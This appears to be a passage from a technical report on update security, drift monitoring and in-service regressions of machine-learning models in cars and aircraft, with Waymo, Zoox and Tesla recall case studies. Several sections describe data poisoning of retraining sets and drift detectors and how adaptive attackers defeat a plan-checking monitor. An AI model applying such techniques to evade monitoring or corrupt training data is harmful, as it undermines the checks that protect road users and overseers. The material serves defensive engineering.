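A manufacturer can protect an update with a digital signature. The manufacturer's release software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and signs the hash with a secret key. The vehicle calculates the hash of the file it received and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone altered a model weight in transit, the check fails and the vehicle rejects the file.

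A valid signature proves that someone with the key approved the file, but not that the file passed the tests. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the cybersecurity regulation for road vehicles, lists as threats both stolen or compromised keys and software manipulated before the update process starts. Every car would accept the file in either case, as it would if an engineer signed the wrong candidate by mistake.

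To prevent this, engineers can record the hash of the tested file and set the release software to sign only that file. They need to hash the file after converting the model to the onboard computer's format, because conversion changes it. The model's output also depends on the library that does its arithmetic, the code that scales the images and the camera's calibration, so the list signed at release should include a hash for each of these. When the car starts, a protected chip can hash the installed files and send the manufacturer a signed list of the results. This list should include a new random number from the manufacturer, so that an attacker cannot reuse an old list.

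Aircraft software usually passes from a supplier to an airline, which loads it onto the aircraft through a device called a data loader. According to minutes published by RTCA (2026), an American aviation standards body, Delta told a meeting in September 2025 that security requirements covered the route from supplier to airline well, but that there were gaps in the controls between airline and aircraft and in the security of data that leaves the aircraft through the loader. Engineers may use those data to look for drift, so the second gap also affects monitoring.

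### Old versions and blocked updates

An old version can have a valid signature and still contain a security flaw that a later version fixed. Cars can guard against being forced back to such a version by storing the lowest permitted security number in a counter that only goes up.

This protection can prevent a return to the older model when a new one turns out to be worse. Suppose version 7 fixes a security flaw, but its pedestrian detector misses more people on wet nights. The car now rejects version 6, so the manufacturer has to release version 8, an untested combination of the old detector and the repaired software. It would be safer to build and test this combination before releasing version 7.

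Checking signatures also doesn't detect an update that never arrives. UNECE lists blocking legitimate updates as a threat, because a car that an attacker has cut off keeps running its old model with no sign of a fault. The manufacturer can notice this if every car regularly reports which version it is running and someone follows up on the cars that stop reporting.

### Planted data in the next training set

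Data poisoning means corrupting or planting training data to change what a model learns. Monitoring can make poisoning easier, because engineers prefer to retrain on unusual images and use drift detectors to help select them.

In a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 cars, the detector selects unusual images for retraining, normally 0.1% of those each car records. An attacker controls ten more cars and makes all their images look unusual, so the detector selects every one. The ordinary cars contribute as many images as 100 cars record, and the attacker's cars contribute as many as ten cars record. About 0.01% of the cars therefore supply 9% of the new training data. If engineers limit each car to twice the normal contribution, the attacker's share falls to 0.02%. However, the limit may also exclude useful images from an ordinary car driving in an unfamiliar town.

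A release gate with a protected test set can catch crude poisoning, as it did with the corrupted labels in the sepsis experiment. But poisoning that affects only one rare type of road sign might not change the model's performance on any tested slice.

Planted images in the reference dataset can also cause the drift detector to classify similar images as normal later, so that no alarm is raised. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied attacks on a system that pairs a malware classifier with a drift detector. Attacks designed for the classifier worked differently against the detector, which has a different purpose and design. A car manufacturer therefore can't assume that a drift detector resists tampering because the driving model does.

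Signing uploaded data shows which car sent it, but images of a staged scene will also carry a valid signature, even if nobody has tampered with the camera. Engineers should record where each image and label came from, so that they can remove everything from one car or labelling team and retrain the model. They should also keep a reference set to which field data is never added automatically.

### What an alarm leaves open

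If fog and a manipulated camera change a drift detector's statistic by the same amount, the alarms look identical. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) shows that common detectors cannot separate data drift from concept drift. Detectors that track errors attribute every alarm to concept drift, and those that track inputs can report only data drift. Oda's own monitor made no mistakes in 40 runs, so its error rate could still be as high as about 9%. But even a correct diagnosis does not show whether someone caused the change on purpose. *ADAPT* (2025) attributes concept drift in malware detection to both benign and malicious changes.

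Engineers who mistake an attack for drift may retrain the model on the attacker's images. If they make the opposite mistake, they may discard the data most needed to train the next version, such as the first images of snow. Until they know the cause, they can store the suspicious data but exclude it from training.

The vehicle has to respond sooner, for example by slowing down or relying less on the affected sensor. But if every alarm switches the function off, an attacker can disable it by triggering alarms. *Monitor and Recover* (2025) argues that systems that only detect a shift and abstain are too conservative for practical use. It recommends monitoring safety properties directly and recovering usable data from the changed inputs.

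Evidence from outside the detector can help identify the cause of a drift alarm. Snow should also appear in weather reports and in other cars' images, whereas tampering with one camera should make it disagree with the car's radar. UNECE suggests comparing data from different sources as a defence against manipulated sensor data. A scratched lens, like tampering with one camera, affects only one car, so a mechanic may still have to inspect the camera.

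### Tests of natural and deliberate changes

*USAD* (2026) compares a natural shift with an attack, using small photographs. The natural shift came from CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of the same kinds of pictures as the CIFAR-10 reference set. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 4 levels out of 255. One test statistic flagged every attacked batch, but it also flagged 7.77% of the natural batches. A higher threshold that flagged only 1% of natural batches would still catch almost all the attacked ones.

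Even a 1% false alarm rate could be too high in service. If one batch in 10,000 is an attack, there will be about 100 false alarms for each attack. The shift in CIFAR-10.1 is also mild. Fog changes images much more, and a threshold that tolerates fog might also let an attack through.

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports weak results for a monitor that checks vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into actions. The monitor compares the model's written plan with what it does. The area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing, was between 0.55 and 0.69 for manipulated images and between 0.46 and 0.63 for images with random noise. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the monitor caught 19% to 38% of the manipulated cases and 8.5% to 20% of the noisy ones. It probably misses cases because a deceived model can make a wrong plan and then follow it consistently.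 An alarm from this monitor is therefore weak evidence that something is wrong, and even weaker evidence of the cause.

The same monitor almost perfectly detected plans in which someone had swapped one object for another, with a score of 0.996. When the attacker adapted to the monitor, the score fell to 0.493. Testing a monitor only against attackers who don't adapt to it can therefore make it look far better than it is.

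A second model with a different design may detect attacks that the first one misses. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested text altered so that one classifier would rate it as safe. That classifier scored the altered text at about 0.01, like ordinary safe text, so its drift monitor missed the attacks. Another classifier's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.78, and its monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 40 test configurations (35%). This detection rate is very uncertain because the experiment had only 22 successful attacks.

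The results from photographs and text do not reliably predict whether a car could distinguish a worn lens from a tampered one. A manufacturer would have to test that on its own cameras, with both worn and tampered lenses.

### What the rules ask of cars

| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where countries apply it | Cybersecurity of a vehicle type and the manufacturer's processes |
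| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary | Cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles |
| ED-202A/DO-326A | A way of showing compliance | The security process for approving an aircraft |
| ED-203A/DO-356A | A way of showing compliance | Methods for carrying out that process |
| Part-IS | Binding in the EU | Information security in aviation organisations |

Regulation 155 requires a cybersecurity management system that covers a vehicle type from development through production and until no vehicle of that type is still in operation. The manufacturer must continually monitor vehicles on the road for attacks and vulnerabilities, and deal with those that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe". At least once a year, it must report the results to the authority and confirm that its protections still work. UNECE allows the authority to withdraw the manufacturer's certificate if the reporting or response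 is inadequate. Without a valid certificate, existing vehicle approvals are also at risk.

This duty might outlast many manufacturers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked the UN working group in May 2026 what should happen to vehicle safety when a manufacturer closes and can no longer meet its obligations after deployment.

Regulation 155 requires lifelong monitoring of security but not of accuracy, so, like Regulation 156, it does not cover a detector that gets worse in its first winter without being attacked. Its list of threats does not name training data, but it does include break-ins to the manufacturer's servers, falsified driving data and manipulated sensor readings, all of which could corrupt a training set. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, so a thorough assessment should cover data poisoning.

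The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the requirements of Regulation 155 map closely to ISO/SAE 21434. Under that standard, engineers identify what needs protection, work out how someone could attack it, and rate the possible harm and the ease of the attack. They then decide how to reduce the risk. For a retrained detector, the things to protect could include the labels and the reference dataset as well as the weights.

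### Aviation standards and the missing part for AI

ED-202A and ED-203A help manufacturers show that an attack on an aircraft's electronics will not make it unsafe. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Civil Aviation Cyber Security Annual Report* (2024) says that a new version of ED-202A, ED-202B/DO-326B, appeared in September 2024 with updated material on security verification and change impact analysis. A year later EASA was still updating its guidance to recognise the new version. In July 2026 EUROCAE published answers to common questions about using ED-202B and ED-203A together (Papageorgiou, 2026, *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*).

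Part-IS requires organisations, including airlines and maintenance companies, to have an information security management system. It is therefore relevant to the people and servers that handle an update, as well as to the aircraft that receives it. Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity* gives its starting date as 16 October 2025 or 22 February 2026, depending on the organisation.

None of these documents was written specifically for machine learning, and the first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 does not cover information security. SAE International and EUROCAE state that their committee approved a security subgroup, SG9, in July 2025. In August 2025, SG9's charter was still in preparation, and its planned work included an analysis of the gaps. The Aerospace Industries Association had already described SG9 as set up in December 2024, with data poisoning, model theft and attacks that confuse neural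 networks among its topics.

Progress since then seems slow. The Aerospace Industries Association's *2025 Civil Aviation Cyber Security Annual Report* (2025), which also includes events from March 2026, mentions that the committee had started SG9 but gives no findings from it. It concludes that cybersecurity "needs more attention" in aviation's work on AI.

According to minutes from December 2025 published by RTCA, EASA's proposed AI rules did not cover cybersecurity, though EASA was considering security work on the datasets used for modelling. In the United States, the FAA has told its advisory committee on aviation cybersecurity to consider AI and machine learning, and the committee's recommendations are due in December 2026. Until guidance appears, an applicant can use the general standards to protect the model file and the aircraft's networks, but will probably have to agree with the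 authority on how to protect the training data.

### An urgent patch to a shared library

A security patch to the library that does a pedestrian detector's arithmetic can change the detector's outputs even if it leaves every weight unchanged. The computer rounds after each calculation, so a patch that changes the order of calculations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot store 100,000,001 exactly and rounds it to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

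Most differences are much smaller, but they can move a score across a threshold. Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian when its score is at least 0.5, and 1% of scores are spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51. A change of up to 0.00001 could flip at most one answer in 100,000. If the detector uses 8-bit numbers and the patch changes how it rounds them, a score could move by a full step of about 0.004, which could flip up to one answer in 250.

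| What can change | What engineers need to rerun |
|---|---|
| Scores and positions of detected people | Old and new versions on the same stored images, with a count of flips in each slice |
| The choice between overlapping detections | Replayed drives, to see whether the detector loses track of anyone |
| Processing time and memory use | Timing tests on the onboard computer under full load |
| Embeddings and uncertainty values | False-alarm tests for the drift detectors and runtime monitors |
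| Handling of damaged or malicious inputs | Security tests and the switch to a safe fallback |

A patch can make a detector too slow even if its outputs stay the same. At 30 frames per second, the detector has about 33 milliseconds to process each image. If it took 31 milliseconds before the patch and the patch adds three, it can no longer process every frame.

The quickest useful check is to run both versions on 10,000 stored images, which takes under six minutes per version at 30 images per second. If every output is identical, then by the rule of three, fewer than 0.03% of similar images would produce different outputs. Engineers who can also show that the patch did not change the arithmetic can reasonably keep the old accuracy results. If any outputs differ, they have to repeat the accuracy tests for every slice, starting with scores close to the threshold.

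In aviation, engineers would also have to recheck, on the target hardware, that the installed model matches the trained one. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) calls this property "verifiable semantic preservation".

Delaying a security patch until every test is finished leaves the fleet exposed. If there is a 0.1% chance each day that someone exploits the flaw, a month of testing carries a risk of about 3%. Releasing the patch after two days reduces this to 0.2%, but might add a 2% risk of a serious fault that the short tests missed, for a total of about 2.2%. The totals are too close to show which release date is safer, especially since nobody would know these probabilities well and the two failures could cause very different harm.

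The manufacturer may be able to reduce both risks by closing the vulnerable connection while engineers finish the tests. Switching off the detector would be a worse choice if automatic emergency braking depends on it. A staged release limits the damage from a faulty patch, but attackers can compare the old and new software to find the flaw. This makes cars still waiting for the patch easier targets, so the stages may have to last days instead of weeks.

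Regulation 155 gives manufacturers a "reasonable timeframe" to patch a vulnerability but does not set a number of days. The manufacturer also has to assess the patch as a software update under Regulation 156, and notify the approval authority if it affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance. An airline may have more time, because pilots can land without a runway detector while engineers test the patch. A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so its operator may have to stop the service.

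## What vehicles and aircraft in service have shown

On 20 August 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, released a software version that made some of its cars drive past stopped school buses. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be about to cross the road. The buses and the traffic law had not changed, so this was a regression rather than drift.

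### An old courtesy and a new prediction

Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the August release changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes determined that a car that had slowed or stopped for a school bus was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to make room while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

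The courtesy feature had not caused this behaviour with the old predictions, and the new predictions may have been better on average. A change impact analysis limited to the prediction software would have missed the fault, because it appeared in another function that used the predictions. Waymo does not say in the report which tests the release had passed, or whether the new method came from retraining a network or rewriting code.

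| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new version |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet is running it |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
| 25 September | First of 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides on a hotfix, outside the normal release schedule |
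| 5 to 17 November | Waymo sends the hotfix to the fleet in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 driving systems |

Waymo detected the 22 September event through field monitoring, but the first cars got the corrected software only six weeks later. The company knows of no collisions caused by the fault.

NHTSA learned of the problem from the media. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the document that opened the investigation, describes an event in Atlanta on the same date, 22 September. A car stopped at a school bus, then drove around the front of it and down its left side while children were getting off on the right. Waymo said, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, that the bus was blocking the driveway the car was leaving and that the bus's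 lights and stop sign were not visible. If so, this failure had a different cause from the one given in the recall report. This may also be a different event from the first one in that report, in which the car slowed to 5 mph but did not stop.

The harm is harder to measure because the release came on 20 August, the day after school started in Austin. School buses had not run over the summer, so the number of cars passing them would have risen in September even with the old software. A fair comparison would use failures per bus encounter in the autumn and the previous spring.

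### One citation per 1.5 million miles

According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks, from mid-September to 17 November, which amounts to about 18 million miles. There were twelve citations in that distance, or one per 1.5 million miles. This estimate is rough because there were so few citations, and its 95% confidence interval runs from one per 0.9 million to one per 2.9 million miles.

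At one citation per 1.5 million miles, a manufacturer relying on ordinary driving would need about 4.5 million miles, by the rule of three, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one citation. Waymo's whole fleet drives that far in 16 days. In a staged release to 5% of the fleet, the updated cars would need 45 weeks, far longer than anyone would wait before updating the rest.

Citations undercount the times cars illegally pass stopped school buses, because someone has to record the car, review the evidence and issue a penalty. The 22 September event led to no citation. In Austin, cameras on the buses record passing cars, but if a bus has no camera, there is no footage to review. Atlanta's police cannot issue ordinary tickets to driverless cars because the courts have no way to process them. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What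 happens now?*, an officer who sees a violation writes a report instead, but the police also review school-bus violations and had mailed Waymo six notices with $1,000 fines.

The count of 12 also includes only citations that Waymo attributed to this fault. Austin ISD, the city's school district, had counted 19 illegal passings by 20 November, about 1.5 a week. At least seven of these are missing from Waymo's 12, perhaps because they happened before 25 September, had another cause or led to no citation. If the true number of events was five times the number of citations, the distance needed for a 95% chance of seeing one would drop from 4.5 million miles to 900,000, which is still a lot for a test fleet.

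Miles are a poor measure of exposure to stopped school buses, because almost all of them are driven with no school bus in sight. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version the car was running during each incident. With this information, engineers could calculate each version's failure rate per encounter.

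If a car meets a stopped school bus once every 1,000 miles, the fleet would have had 18,000 encounters in the nine weeks, with one citation per 1,500. By the same rule, 4,500 simulated encounters would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure serious enough for a citation. At one minute each, these would take 75 hours on one simulator, or less than an hour on 100 in parallel. Testers might need far fewer if they focused on layouts in which the car might seem to block the bus.

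The simulation would have to be closed-loop, because the fault appears only after the car has slowed or stopped and then decides what to do next. The simulated bus would also have to behave in a way that triggers the wrong prediction. Even a test with a stopped school bus might never have set off the courtesy feature if the car stopped well behind the bus.

### Whether the fix worked

Waymo told reporters in early December that the update had made its cars better than human drivers at dealing with school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That does not establish stability, because a version can be better than human drivers and still worse than the version before it. Engineers need to compare each version with both human drivers and the previous version.

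The Austin school district disputed the fix because five of its 19 incidents came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. These five are weak evidence against the fix because the cars may still have been running the old software. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the 19 videos between 19 August and 14 November, and the rollout did not finish until 17 November.

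Later events are harder to explain away. On 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the school police officer quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. By late January the district had documented 23 incidents, Education Week (2026) reported. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes another on 25 March.

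In Austin, the fix seems to have reduced the number of incidents but not ended them. There were 19 incidents in the roughly 12 weeks before mid-November and four in the ten weeks after. If seven of those ten were school weeks, the rate fell from 1.5 a week to about 0.6. If the underlying rate had not changed, a drop this large would happen by chance about 4% of the time. This calculation assumes that Waymo drove as much near Austin's schools in both periods, which cannot be checked from the district's figures.

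At least one later incident had an additional cause that the hotfix could not have removed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

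Here the car's first response was right and the human's answer was wrong. A regression test of the driving software alone would not have caught the human's error, because it would not cover remote assistance, which is also part of the deployed system. A count of illegal passings therefore combines different faults, so the total can stay the same while one fault disappears and another becomes more common.

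Atlanta's figures raise the same problem. The city's schools had counted six incidents since May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blames. Waymo's account can still be correct if the earliest incidents had another cause, but then fixing the release would not be expected to end all such incidents. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, judges that the recall did not fully address the problem. He expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so an independent account of the causes may not appear before 2027 or 2028.

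In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA's stated reason, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, was that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. However, the totals that the two school districts had published by January show about 25 incidents before the rollout finished and seven after it, so NHTSA presumably has further reports, from later months, other cities or Waymo itself.

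The remedy could still have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. The faulty version was in wide use for nine weeks, while the period after the fix contains about 36 school weeks. If there were 12 incidents in the first period and the weekly rate then fell by 70%, there would still be about 14 more in the second. NHTSA needs the number of bus encounters in each period to tell a failed remedy from a partial one.

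Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, a period of about 20 school weeks. By the rule of three, the rate of citations is probably below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the rate of incidents that Austin alone had reported the previous autumn. This is good evidence of improvement if cameras and police recorded violations as thoroughly as before. But citations are not the same as incidents, and it is unclear whether Waymo counts Atlanta's mailed notices as citations. If the improvement is real, later changes probably account for much of it, because incidents continued for months after the November hotfix.

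### Recalls of software that no longer runs

In the United States, a recall is a formal notice that a vehicle has a safety defect, together with a free remedy, which does not have to involve a workshop visit. In 2021 Tesla updated its Autopilot driver-assistance software over the air to recognise parked emergency vehicles better. NHTSA demanded to know why Tesla had not filed a recall (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices*, 2021). It told the company that a manufacturer must file one whenever an over-the-air update mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety (NHTSA, 2021).

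The agency took the same position with Waymo. On 24 November, NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it had developed a fix for the school-bus problem and whether it would file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). By then every car had the new software. Waymo filed the recall 16 days after the email, and its recall report required no further action.

A company can file a recall months after it has updated the software across its fleet. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns cars that hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA and Waymo identified 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024. A software version first released in November 2024 made such collisions much less likely, and the whole fleet had it by 26 December. Waymo filed the recall in May 2025, more than four months later, to meet its reporting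 obligations.

Recall dates are a very misleading guide to when a fleet got worse, and the number of vehicles recalled is just as easy to misread. Waymo reported the school-bus defect in 100% of systems because all 3,067 had run the faulty software, but only a few are known to have passed a bus.

The number of recalls is not a fair measure of stability, because a company that files for every flaw will look worse than one that fixes them without filing. Companies do not file recalls for updates that go well, so the recall record cannot show what proportion of updates cause a regression. A model that gets slightly worse without posing an unreasonable risk does not have to appear in the record. Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that Waymo supports further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to automated-driving software that changes over time.

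### Floods, roadworks and smoke

Some failures in service do not come from a particular release. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 driving systems of two generations, with software going back to March 2022. The company does not blame any one version, so the failure looks like a weakness that had existed for years rather than a regression.

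Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain. On the same day, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall in May, and NHTSA reminded the company that it had to describe that remedy in an amended report.

Narrowing the domain works quickly and does not risk a new regression in the driving model, but it makes stability harder to judge. If a fleet stops driving in heavy rain, its failure rate per mile may improve even though the model handles rain no better than before. The new restrictions also need testing, since an error in a map or weather forecast could still send a car towards the water.

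Waymo's response to freeway roadworks shows how a restriction can end too early. On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a closed lane into active roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found and addressed the root causes.

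Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the system failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. As with the school buses, a rule meant to make driving safer could lead a car into danger. The recall covers 3,871 systems. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June, more than five weeks after the second restriction.

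The seven cars of 18 May all had the same driving system, whereas seven human drivers would have had different habits. If the cars met the same kind of closure, their failures were close to being one failure repeated seven times. Incidents in such a fleet come in bursts, so calculations that treat each one as independent, including the mileage estimate for the school buses, make the results look more precise than they are.

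The robotaxi company Zoox issued a recall after a single event. On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox vehicle drove through heavy smoke into the scene of a fire, braked hard and tried to steer away before it stopped. Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 vehicles and software in use since 23 April. Zoox strengthened its measures for keeping vehicles away from active fires and released new software on 15 July.

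A single event gives almost no information about a rate, because at 95% confidence the expected number in the same amount of driving could be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6. The start date of 23 April does not show that the version released that day introduced the weakness. The same caution applies to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*, which covers an earlier recall of 332 vehicles that sometimes crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections.

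### A rollback within a day

In another case, Tesla found and reversed a bad update within hours. It sent the update to drivers in an early-access programme late on Saturday 23 October 2021, and by the next morning customers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) traces the problem to a communication fault between two chips when a car woke from a low-power state. The neural networks that process the video then ran less consistently and produced false speed readings for other vehicles.

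On Sunday, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it. On other cars, it switched off the collision warning and emergency braking or restored an earlier version of the software. Engineers reproduced the fault by that evening, tested a correction overnight and began sending it out on Monday. The recall covered 11,728 vehicles. Tesla had received 39 customer reports that might relate to the fault and knew of no crashes.

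Tesla does not suggest that the networks themselves were at fault. Running both versions on stored images would probably have shown no difference, because the trouble started only during a real car's wake-up sequence. A hardware-in-the-loop test that included this sequence could have caught it.

The speed of the response also depended on the kind of error. A driver notices at once when the car brakes for nothing. Nobody may notice when a system fails to brake for something that turns out not to matter, and a passenger looking at a phone may not realise that the taxi has passed a school bus. Customer reports therefore reveal false positives quickly but are a poor way to find missed hazards. While the temporary remedy was in place, cars lacked emergency braking, a protection drivers normally relied on.

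| Recall | Driving systems or vehicles | Does the manufacturer blame one release? | First response | From first known event to recall decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses | 3,067 | Yes | Hotfix | 71 days |
| Waymo, flooded roads | 3,791 | No | Narrower domain, same day | 4 days |
| Waymo, freeway roadworks | 3,871 | No | Restrictions on freeway driving | 58 days |
| Zoox, smoke | 105 | No | Stronger measures to avoid fires | 17 days |
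| Tesla, false braking | 11,728 | Yes | Rollback or function switched off | 2 days |

All five explanations come from the manufacturers, who have the logs and know the software best but benefit if the cause is narrow and already repaired. The school-bus case shows why an outside check is valuable. Waymo's report described a single interaction between two functions, while the NTSB's account of a later incident also included a remote assistant's mistake.

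Unlike laboratory tests, these records involve real roads, children and distances, in scenarios nobody chose in advance. They are strong evidence that regressions and hidden weaknesses reach the public despite testing before release, but much weaker evidence of how common such failures are. The number of encounters is mostly unknown, and which events became public depended on cameras, reporters and school districts willing to complain.

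### What a record from aviation would have to contain

Approved onboard models in aircraft do not yet have a comparable record. Authorities have only begun to accept neural networks, at the lowest level of safety importance, so there has been little time to observe how these models age in service. A lack of incidents or published failures would not show that the models are stable, because they have few flight hours and because pilots and conventional systems can compensate for a model that is getting worse.

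Models on the ground could provide evidence sooner. The pandemic was a severe natural test for those that predict air traffic, because most flights over Europe stopped within weeks in the spring of 2020. But whether a model passed depends on how its operator measures error. Suppose a model predicts how many aircraft will enter a piece of airspace each hour. Before the pandemic, 50 aircraft enter each hour and the model is typically off by five. Once traffic collapses, six enter and it is typically off by three. Its error has fallen by 40% when measured in aircraft, but risen from 10% to 50% when measured as a share of traffic.

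Models that predict delays could also look better during the pandemic simply because fewer flights were late. If 20% of flights are late before the pandemic and 5% during it, the accuracy of a model that always predicts an on-time arrival rises from 80% to 95%, even though the model hasn't changed. A useful record would give monthly errors separately for late and punctual flights, from before traffic collapsed until well after it recovered, and would state when engineers retrained the model. A version fitted to the light traffic of 2020 could do well for a year and then fail when passengers returned.

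Models that monitor engine health are hard to verify because mechanics act on their warnings. If mechanics remove an engine after a model warns of wear, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. An inspection can show that the warning was justified, but engines without a warning get less attention, so faults the model misses may stay hidden until a breakdown. A fall in the number of warnings could therefore mean that engines are healthier or that the model no longer detects wear. To tell which, an airline could record the condition of engines without a warning whenever scheduled maintenance opens them, and compare the share of missed faults from year to year.
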